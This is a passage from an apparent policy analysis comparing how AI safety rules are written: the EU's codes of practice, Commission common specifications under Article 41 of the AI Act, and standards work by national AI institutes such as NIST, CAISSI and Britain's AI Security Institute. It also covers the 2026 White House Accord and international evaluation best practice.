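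The code became shorter and less specific during drafting, and each change made it easier for companies to sign but made compliance harder to check. The number of commitments fell from eighteen in the third draft to twelve in the final version. The experts had planned to include key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for checking whether a measure works. The second draft had some examples, but the final text has none. The Commission accepted this because implementation was at an early stage, and encouraged signatories to consider developing some later. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the experts also cut detail on what a company's framework for assessing systemic risk should contain, and relied more on general principles.

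### From a duty in the Act to a test in the laboratory

The code has three chapters, and a company can sign one without the others, as xAI did. The Transparency chapter contains a form on which any provider of a general-purpose model can record what regulators and downstream companies need to know about the model. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that the Act requires, including steps to keep known piracy websites out of the training data. Ten of the twelve commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risks.

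Model evaluation illustrates how that chapter works. Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. An engineer relying only on the Act would not know which dangers to test for, who should do the testing, or what should happen after a bad result.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Under the code, the company must first identify this as a systemic risk and then analyse it, partly by testing whether the model can give such help. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists red-teaming (staged attacks by testers) and simulations among the methods. Others must be able to reproduce the evaluations, and the company must use the results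 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It should also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

Before the release, the company has to write a Model Report on how it has assessed and reduced the risk. It must keep the report up to date (Jones Day, *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires the company to keep monitoring the model once it is on the market. The AI Office explained in July 2026 that this can include studying how people use the model, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). A short duty in the Act has thus become a series of tasks, and an inspector can ask to see the test results and the report.

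The final code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the company has to justify them. In the first draft, the experts had suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a certain dangerous capability would need certain safeguards. Under the final text, two companies could get the same result on the same test, make opposite decisions about release, and both claim to have followed the code.

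Other gaps in the code have emerged in use. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026, eleven months after the code was published, the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified an outside evaluator needs to be. In July it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with the signatories. A company with such a clause in its safety policy could consider deploying an unsafe model because a competitor had already done so. Uuk reports that the AI Office told the companies they could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence and safeguards.

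That discussion took place in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories set up this group and the AI Office chairs it. Independent experts wrote the code, but the regulator and the regulated companies now interpret it together. The safeguards on the chairs' independence did not cover this work, although the interpretation of a clause can matter as much as its wording.

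### Why supporters prefer a code

The experts took 40 weeks from the first plenary to the final text. ISO and IEC allow almost that long by default for ballots and comments alone. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took more than three years from request to citation.

Part of the difference comes from the subject. The standards committee wrote for products as different as medical software and recruitment tools, and its text had to be exact enough to support a presumption of conformity. The chairs wrote their longest chapter for a handful of similar companies, and they could leave hard questions to those companies or to the AI Office. Even so, they had a usable document ready when the duties took effect, and legislators did not have to postpone those duties as they did the ones for high-risk systems. A somewhat vague code that is ready on time protects people better than an exact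 standard for a duty that does not yet apply.

Supporters also value the chairs' independence from the companies. Zenner and Kutterer, writing before the appointments, called the chairs the "de facto pen holders" and argued that their independence would be crucial to the code's credibility. The 2018 disinformation code had shown the danger of letting companies draft their own commitments.

The chairs were less independent of the AI Office. The Office chose them, followed their work throughout and later judged the result. It also proposed a list of systemic risks, which one working group used as its starting point. A supporter can answer that closeness to a regulator does less damage than closeness to a company, because only the regulator has a public mandate. This is reasonable as long as nobody presents the code as a view from outside government.

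Open comment is another argument for the model. Anybody could read all three drafts on the Commission's website, whereas experts at CEN and CENELEC are not allowed to reveal their working drafts. Participants paid no fee and did not have to go through a national committee. The main difficulty was the short comment period. Two weeks is very little time for a small organisation to study a technical draft, consult its members and write a response, and the comment period for the second draft ran over Christmas. MediaLaws argues that the schedule favoured large organisations with staff to spare. The charge is fair, and the code was finished quickly partly because participants were given so little time.

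Finally, the AI Office can have the code revised without a new round of national ballots. The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027, and the AI Office may start an update earlier if the technology or the risks change. In their first draft, the experts also wanted to refer companies to sources that change over time, such as incident databases, so that parts of the code would stay current without redrafting.

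A code that is easy to update can be weakened as easily as it can be strengthened. The Commission has said that the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process" for updates, but it has not promised that independent chairs will write them or that there will be three rounds of comment. Anyone who accepts the code because of how the experts made it has reason to ask that updates follow the same procedure.

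### Whom the chairs represent

Nobody elected the chairs, and no group of citizens or companies chose them as representatives. MediaLaws objects that all the writing was done by people the AI Office had appointed "based on a political choice", and not by the hundreds of working-group members. It adds that some of the chairs were neither EU citizens nor attached to EU institutions. Lawyers writing for the IAPP worried instead that the chairs included too many academics and had too little practical experience.

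Article 56 does not support MediaLaws's further argument that the procedure contradicted it. Article 56 tells the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that "take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", including the people affected. Drafters can take account of people's interests without including them in the drafting, although it is then harder to be sure that they have done so.

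The participants were there to speak for publishers, start-ups or consumers, and the chairs were there to weigh what they heard against the Act. The chairs represent nobody and, like a judge in a lawsuit, they should not. A committee of delegates does not solve the problem of representation either, because the delegates come from organisations that can spare an expert for several years.

Unlike judges, the chairs had no duty to explain why they rejected a comment, and nobody who lost an argument could appeal. The AI Office could improve this with little effort by requiring the chairs to publish a reply to the main objections after each round, along with their declarations of interest.

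The AI Office had the legal power to reject the chairs' work, and such a power is central to accountability in Bovens's sense. But the power was awkward to use, because the Office had chosen the chairs and supported them for most of a year, and by 1 August 2025 a refusal would have left companies without an agreed way to comply the next day. The AI Board was in a better position to judge, because it had not appointed the chairs and its members answer to national governments. The chairs had also presented their work to the Board and to a working group of the European Parliament in December 2024, when there was still time to change the text.

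The objection that unelected experts would impose their own values is strongest where the chairs had to decide questions that expertise cannot settle. Computer scientists can say how to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance of disaster the public should accept in return for a useful product. The chairs mostly left that decision to the companies, so the fear has largely not come true. The outcome is hardly more democratic, however, since an AI company represents its owners and has money at stake.

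Experts can therefore defend their right to write the code, because elected legislators asked for one and representatives of the member states accepted the result. This defense depends on the text staying within the Act, and some in industry have disputed that it does. The experts would have a much weaker claim to set the acceptable level of risk, which someone with a public mandate still needs to do.

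### The code on marking AI-generated content

The AI Office used this approach again for Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that a machine can detect it, and to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. On 4 September 2025, two months after the experts finished the first code, the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) invited participants to help draft a code on these duties.

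The procedure was much the same, on a smaller scale. The AI Office appointed six independent experts, who led two working groups and consulted more than 187 participants in three rounds, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. As before, nobody was paid, and the AI Office could publish the chairs' declarations of interest but did not promise to. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* adds that nobody could be both a chair and a participant.

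| | General-purpose AI code | Marking code |
|---|---|---|
| Call for participants | 30 July 2024 | 4 September 2025 |
| Experts who led the drafting | 13 | 6 |
| Working groups | 4 | 2 |
| Participants | More than 1,400 | More than 187 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Commission's opinion | 1 August 2025 | 8 July 2026 |
| Duties took effect | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026, with four more months to mark output from existing systems |

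The Commission reached its opinion on the marking code more than three weeks before the duties began, and the AI Board endorsed the code a day later (Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). A refusal would still have been inconvenient, but less so than in 2025. Companies could sign before the assessments, on condition that both were positive. The experts also separated legally required measures from purely voluntary ones, so a company can more easily see whether a chair is explaining the Act or adding to it.

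A dispute over text watermarks shows that drafting under independent chairs can work fairly well. A text watermark slightly changes which words a model chooses, in a pattern that software can later detect, and critics said this must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The experts discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to Uuk's summary of a Euractiv report. The process drew on the companies' knowledge of their own systems but left the decision to the chairs, one of whom defended it in public. But researchers can't measure what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, as they can measure a watermark's effect on a short text.

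The AI Office and the AI Board used to assess each code separately. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that, under the 2026 amendment to the Act, the Commission now gives a single opinion after consulting the Board. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the Commission may now write common rules only if it finds a code inadequate. The new procedure is quicker, but the member states, through the Board, now only advise. Theirs was the only formal assessment that did not come from the institution that appoints the chairs. The Commission now organises the drafting and alone decides whether the result is good enough, which brings a code closer to a document that the Commission writes itself.

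## The case for specifications written by the European Commission

Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from the Swedish National Board of Trade, counts ten EU product laws that already provide for them. In 2022, for example, the Commission adopted common specifications that state how well the highest-risk diagnostic tests, including tests for HIV, have to perform. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power, which some experts would like it to use for questions about fundamental rights.

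### When the Commission may act

The text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page allows common specifications only after the ordinary route has failed. The Commission must have asked the European standards organisations for a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have happened:

- none of the organisations accepted the request;
- they missed the deadline;
- their standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
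- their standards do not comply with the request.

Even then, the Commission cannot adopt its own specifications if it has already cited a harmonised standard for the same requirements in the *Official Journal*, or expects to cite one "within a reasonable period".

For example, CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline for the standards on data bias and human oversight, and the Commission has cited no standard on either subject. The only open question is what counts as a reasonable period, which the Act does not define. A further year's wait would have been hard to call reasonable when the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Most of them now start in December 2027, so the Commission could defend waiting considerably longer.

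Article 41 also covers the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, but the Commission has never requested standards for those duties. It could write common specifications for frontier AI only if it first requested standards and the request failed. The Commission also has a separate power to write common rules in place of a code of practice, but it cannot use that power while it considers the existing code adequate.

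Before drafting, the Commission must tell a committee of member-state representatives that it believes the conditions are met. While drafting, it must consult the AI Act's advisory forum, but it need not follow the forum's advice. The Commission appoints most of the forum's members, from industry, academia and civil society, while CEN, CENELEC, ETSI and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights have permanent seats.

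The member states then vote in committee under the EU's examination procedure. A draft passes if at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, support it. If a majority of that size votes against the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it as it stands. If neither side reaches the threshold, the Commission can often still adopt it, but not if most of the countries oppose the draft or if it concerns the protection of human health or safety. Many AI specifications would concern health or safety, so the Commission would probably need a qualifying majority in favour to adopt them.

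A system that follows the common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from them must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. A company that ignores a harmonised standard has a lighter burden, because it can argue directly from the statute without comparing its product to the standard. Common specifications are therefore less voluntary than standards, though not compulsory.

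The Commission's specifications may also be short-lived. A member state that finds a specification inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may amend the text. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it has to repeal the specification. A company that designed its product around the specification would then have to check the product against the standard.

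### Why supporters want a public author

EU product law is supposed to leave only technical questions to the standards bodies. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the example of boats. EU law sets the maximum noise in decibels and leaves engineers to work out how to build a boat that quiet. The draft AI Act, by contrast, asked for an "appropriate level of accuracy" in systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

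When the police use such a system to look for suspects in a crowd, accepting a looser match means missing fewer suspects but flagging more innocent people. Engineers can measure both errors at every setting, but they are not trained to judge how many innocent people the police may stop to find one more suspect.

Galvagna concludes that the Act in effect hands such decisions to private bodies that seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. She interviewed only a few people and calls her research inconclusive. Standard setters have since given her conclusion some support when they told Pouget and Zuhdi that they had no authority to decide what risks to rights are acceptable.

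Galvagna thought that more civil-society members on the committees would broaden the range of views but probably not supply the missing political and legal guidance. She suggested that the Commission use common specifications for the safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards leave out. A public benchmarking institute could also take up questions that the committee avoids or answers badly.

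The Commission has a better claim to make these choices than a private committee does. The European Parliament can dismiss it, and national governments vote on its specifications. The specifications are also EU law, which anyone can read for free in every official language, whereas standards bodies usually sell their documents. Someone wrongly flagged by a system could look up the rule that was supposed to protect them.

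But if the tolerable number of false matches is a political question, the legislators who wrote "appropriate" into the law should obviously answer it. Galvagna herself says that the European Parliament is responsible for defining the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard, and the Parliament has no vote on common specifications. Legislators could hardly set a figure for every use of AI, so in practice the choice is usually between the Commission and the standards committee. On a question of rights the Commission is preferable, though a poor substitute for a decision in the law itself.

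### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, chief executive of Beyond Reach Consulting, propose dividing standards into two tracks by subject, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. On Track 1, the standards bodies would keep standards meant mainly to make products work together or to provide minimum health and safety protection. On Track 2, the Commission would preside over common specifications for products that affect many groups in many settings, including where those groups' interests conflict with the provider's or where protecting them is politically contested.

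Yeung and Shaw think the current process lets well-resourced companies shape standards to suit themselves. Yeung calls the standards for high-risk AI a good example of work that needs a more open and publicly accountable process. Much of JTC 21's current work would therefore presumably move to Track 2.

Human oversight is a useful test of Commission-written specifications because it involves both engineering and politics. Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or tell its customer which measures to put in place.

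An employer might use AI to screen 10,000 job applications. If the system rejects 9,000 and a recruiter checks each rejection, the checks take 300 hours at two minutes each, or 50 hours at 20 seconds each.

A standards committee on Track 1 could devise a test of whether the recruiter's check works. Testers might hide 100 wrongly rejected applications among the 9,000 and count how many the recruiter reinstates. Suppose the count is 80 at the slower pace and 40 at the faster one. The committee could specify how to choose the hidden cases and how often to repeat the test, so that two laboratories would get similar results.

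It is a political question whether 40 is enough. The faster check saves the employer 250 hours, while 40 more of the wrongly rejected applicants lose their chance of the job. On Track 2, the Commission would publish a draft minimum, hear from employers, trade unions and equality groups, and put the text to the member states. Other parts of the requirement divide in a similar way:

| Part of human oversight | Work for a standards body | Question for a public process |
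|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes | A repeatable test of how many the recruiter catches | How many missed mistakes are acceptable |
| Overruling the system | A common format for recording each changed decision | Whether the recruiter needs a manager's permission |
| Stopping the system | How the control works and how fast it takes effect | Which problems oblige the employer to use it |
| Avoiding undue trust | Screen designs that make people look at the evidence | Whether the recruiter must see the file before the score |

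Yeung and Shaw's criteria would not divide the requirement like this, because they assign each standard to a single track. A recruitment tool would probably belong on Track 2 and a factory robot on Track 1, yet Article 14 applies the same wording to both when they count as high-risk. It would be more practical for the standards bodies to write the tests and the Commission to set the thresholds. But the Commission would then depend on the committee's timetable again, since a minimum score is meaningless without an agreed test.

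Somebody would also have to choose the track, and companies would have an incentive to argue that their product raises only technical questions. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that this problem is unresolved and call for further work on the criteria and institutions.

Track 2 cannot be the first choice under present law, because Article 41 requires the Commission to try the standards bodies first. Yeung therefore saw the missed deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to step in. The Commission could lawfully do so if it expected no standard within a reasonable period, but Article 41 would not require it to run the open, participatory process she wants.

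### What the critics fear

Kommerskollegium wants harmonised standards to remain the main way of showing compliance, with common specifications only in "well-defined exceptional cases". It complains that the rules on when the Commission may use common specifications are vague and do not clearly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. The criticism concerns Omnibus IV, a 2025 package in which the Commission proposed to extend common specifications to sixteen more directives and regulations. It does not apply to Article 41, which allows common specifications only after a request for harmonised standards has failed.

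The AI Act might well have deserved the same criticism in its original form. The European Commission's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration* (2021), a set of slides on the first draft, describes a power to adopt common specifications if standards did not exist or were insufficient, or if the Commission saw a need to address specific safety or rights concerns. Legislators replaced these grounds with the conditions in the final Act. The European Parliament has also tried to narrow Omnibus IV by limiting common specifications to a last resort for urgent concerns that other measures cannot adequately address.

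Kommerskollegium's criticism about consultation is stronger. Under Article 41 the Commission has to consult only the advisory forum, and nothing replaces the public enquiry that a harmonised standard goes through. The Commission usually posts important drafts of this kind online for four weeks, but this is its own policy, not a requirement of Article 41. A small charity outside the forum could therefore depend on the Commission's goodwill for its only chance to comment. The Commission could fix this without new legislation by promising to consult openly and publish a reply to the main objections.

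Industry groups worry that specifications written by the Commission would leave out the people who know the products. FEM, a European association of makers of materials-handling equipment such as cranes, joined a coalition that warned that Omnibus IV could undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry. Companies have an obvious interest in continuing to write the standards, but opposition also comes from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting. KAN published a critical assessment of common specifications in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

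For AI, the concern about expertise is serious. Even JTC 21 lacked people who could write some of the standards. The Commission could recruit outsiders, as it did for the code of practice, but the code left many of the hardest measurements to the companies, whereas common specifications would have to be exact enough to support a presumption of conformity. The concern applies much less to setting thresholds, because technical knowledge gives a committee no special insight into how many applicants an employer may wrongly reject.

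The remaining objection concerns international standards. Kommerskollegium fears that common specifications will drift away from them and weaken European companies abroad.

Europe's cooperation with ISO and IEC was already under strain for another reason. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards, and ISO and IEC, which sell their standards, sued the Commission. By the time of Kommerskollegium's brief, the Commission had received no ISO- or IEC-based harmonised standards to cite since that month. Common specifications could make the dispute worse. ISO and IEC may sue if the Commission copies their text into a legal act that is free to read, but leaving the text out would move European rules further from those used elsewhere.

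The loss would be smaller for rights questions, because there may be no suitable international text to adopt, as JTC 21 found with ISO/IEC 42001. Trading partners can also comment on EU plans through the WTO. The *EU reply to comments from China* (2026), for example, answers Chinese comments on the Omnibus IV proposal. Commenting does not give foreign governments a vote, whereas they can vote on an ISO draft through their national standards bodies.

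### The October 2026 reform proposal

The Commission has so far been in no hurry to use its power. In October 2025 it was not considering common specifications for AI, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, and it still had no plans for them the following February. It may have judged that a rival text would discourage the volunteers on JTC 21 just as they were trying to finish. The postponement of the high-risk duties later made common specifications much less urgent.

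A wider reform was already under way. The Commission opened a public consultation on the 2012 standardisation regulation in September 2025, and its single market strategy had already named slow standard-setting as a key barrier (European Commission, *Commission seeks views on future of European Standardisation*, 2025). It proposed a replacement for the regulation on 6 October 2026.

EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes common specifications in the proposal as a "targeted fallback measure", so the Commission would use them only when standards fail. This is close to what Kommerskollegium asked for, but it does not give Yeung and Shaw the public process they wanted as the normal route for contested questions.

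The proposal would also set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests. This could affect Article 41, because a missed deadline is one of the events that allow the Commission to act. The conflicting dates for JTC 21's last deadline show why clearer deadlines would help. A standards body that knew exactly when it could lose its monopoly might also work faster, or less thoroughly.

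Other changes would let companies make more use of technical specifications from bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, under defined conditions and safeguards, and rely on interim documents while a full standard was still in preparation. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by a Greek open-technology organisation, describes the opening to other bodies as perhaps the most important change. The Commission could send its requests directly to these bodies, which already write many of the most important software standards, often through open procedures, but have no official recognition in the EU.

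For AI safety, letting the Commission turn to specialist groups could matter more than the clause on common specifications. If JTC 21 could not write a test for biased data, the Commission could ask such a group to write it instead of writing it itself. This would help with the shortage of expertise, but private bodies would still make the political choices unless the Commission kept those choices for itself in the request.

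ΕΕΛΛΑΚ supports the opening but wants common specifications to stay a last resort in strictly defined cases. It also points out that the procedure for them differs from the one in Omnibus IV, so the Commission has two versions of the same instrument before the legislature. To limit the overlap, the European Parliament proposed that the Commission's powers under Omnibus IV should end once the revised standardisation law enters into force.

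The proposal would make the committees more open by requiring standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard. Galvagna had trouble finding people to interview because the names of JTC 21's experts were generally not public. Dedicated repositories would also give free access to standards developed under EU law, which would remove one advantage that common specifications now have.

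SMEunited, the European association of small companies, fears that the plan would reduce their role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation, according to a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, SMEunited and two other groups welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation.

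The European Parliament and the Council must still adopt the proposal, and either can change it. KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* reported that the Commission planned to revise the EU's general framework for product law and its market surveillance rules in parallel, which gives negotiators a lot to settle at once. Until then, the 2012 regulation remains in force, and the Commission can use Article 41 for the missing AI standards if it changes its mind.

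## The case for standards led by national governments and their AI institutes

Several national governments have AI institutes, where engineers test frontier models before the public can use them. The institutes also publish methods for testing these models. Britain set up its institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries.

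Most of what the institutes publish is advice, but their governments can press for it to be followed or make it law, and they have approached this in very different ways.

### Early access, secrets and elections

Supporters of this route argue first that an institute can sometimes study a model that is still secret, while a standards committee works mainly from published research and what its members' employers allow them to share. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the American institute had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after deployment. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. An institute that sees a safeguard fail in such a test can start writing guidance before the model is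 released.

Governments also have information about threats that they cannot publish. For example, a good test of whether a model would help a terrorist group make a pathogen would concentrate on the steps where such groups get stuck. Intelligence services may know which steps those are, but a university team would have to guess. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have a unique ability to use national security information in their tests.

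However, outsiders cannot fully check a test built on secret information. As a compromise, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators state their aims and methods clearly but hold back sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks (summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Other scientists could then criticise a test's design, but they would still have to trust the institute about the questions used.

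The third argument is that governments are democratically accountable. Ministers answer to voters, at least indirectly, and a parliament can question the head of an institute or cut its budget. Experts who chair a code and engineers who sit on a standards committee do not answer to voters, so a government has a better claim than either group to decide how much risk the public should bear. But few people base their vote on AI testing, and an American decision about an American model also affects people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections.

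### NIST's frameworks and zero drafts

Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published it in January 2023 after receiving about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. Companies are not required to use the framework.

The NIST framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wanted to use AI to decide which emergency patients to see first would begin by making somebody responsible for the system (govern). It would then work out which patients the system might serve badly (map), compare error rates between those groups (measure), and decide whether to fix, restrict or abandon the system (manage). Like the European code of practice for general-purpose models, the framework lets the organisation decide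 what error rate is acceptable.

Legislators elsewhere can give the framework legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. The law refers to the most recent version of the guidance, so when NIST revises it, the requirements for the defence change.

In 2025, NIST began an experiment it calls "zero drafts". It picks a subject that lacks standards, collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, and writes a preliminary text. After taking comments, it hands the text to a private standards organisation, whose members can rewrite it and must take it through their own consensus procedure. Early subjects included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets.

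Zero drafts could help committees like the European JTC 21, whose drafting group had to appeal for contributions to its standard on datasets. A committee can criticise a complete text much faster than it can write one. Zero drafts don't shorten the ballots, and whoever writes the first draft has some influence over what the committee later argues about. But NIST gives up control once a private committee's rules take over, so anyone who trusts consensus standards has little reason to object.

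NIST also houses the American AI institute, which has had three names in about three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

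NIST's AI center has changed its name more than its role. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The center also publishes methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. An evaluator might give two groups of beginners the same laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare their success rates. Companies, regulators and critics could all use an agreed method for this comparison, whatever policy they favor.

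### Government access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. By early July, officials were discussing voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Late that month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that a final version was close, but that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether a company could really decline. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers.

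Developers had reason to doubt that they could decline a voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In an October 2026 account of the episode, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order says it imposes no licensing requirement. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks will probably agree to a review.

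The framework therefore gives the government real influence over releases, but it is a poor example of a standard. With a published standard, companies know in advance what they have to do, and everyone else can judge whether the requirements are sensible.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the administration announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The vice president presented it as evidence that the government preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

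The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems, to accept independent assessments, and to have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement.

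The Accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies have since agreed with the administration's AI task force:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
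| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

The dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. A journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor. The minimum standards will be harder to judge because they are internal. The government has set a January deadline for them but left their content to the companies, so six companies could meet it with six quite different documents, one of which could set a very low minimum.

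This also limits what the auditors can do. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a set of criteria. If the company wrote the criteria, a clean report shows only that it followed its own rules, which may not be adequate. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that nobody checks the auditors themselves. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do audits, but the gap she identifies is real.

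Opinions about the Accord depend largely on what people expect to follow it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he says it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

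Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the agreement legal force. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, may instead let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. In that case, the government would at most supervise a consortium.

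### Britain's move towards best practice

In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explained how the institute would contribute.

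AISI argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It is especially concerned that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. If so, a standard that applies only at release comes too late. For example, a company that tests an agent's hacking skills has to keep the agent contained during the test, long before it decides whether to sell it. AISI wants to help developers, governments and others work out technical practices and controls for these problems. CAISSI has also been working on key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

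AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Like NIST with its zero drafts, it wants to supply the standards bodies with material rather than replace them.

This order of work helps in a young field because a committee that fixes a method too early may oblige companies to keep using it after researchers have found a better one, whereas an institute can revise its advice. The disadvantage is that developers under commercial pressure can ignore the advice, and those that most need it are the most likely to ignore it.

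### How ten institutes agreed on a document

In November 2024, institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed an international network. The United Kingdom coordinates its work, and China is not a member. The network has since dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* explains the change as a shift towards comparable scientific methods.

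The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations of large language models, the type of model behind chatbots. In these evaluations, software gives a model a set of tasks and scores each answer without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the scoring, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

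It covers how evaluators can choose an objective and suitable tasks, which settings and scoring rules make results comparable, and what records to keep. It also covers capability elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 40 hacking tasks and one attempt at each, and the model completes 12. A second evaluator gives it better tools and ten attempts at each task, and it completes 26. The first evaluator would report a success rate of 30 per cent and the second 65 per cent. A company could truthfully cite the lower figure as evidence that its model is fairly safe, even though an attacker would have no reason to stop after one attempt.

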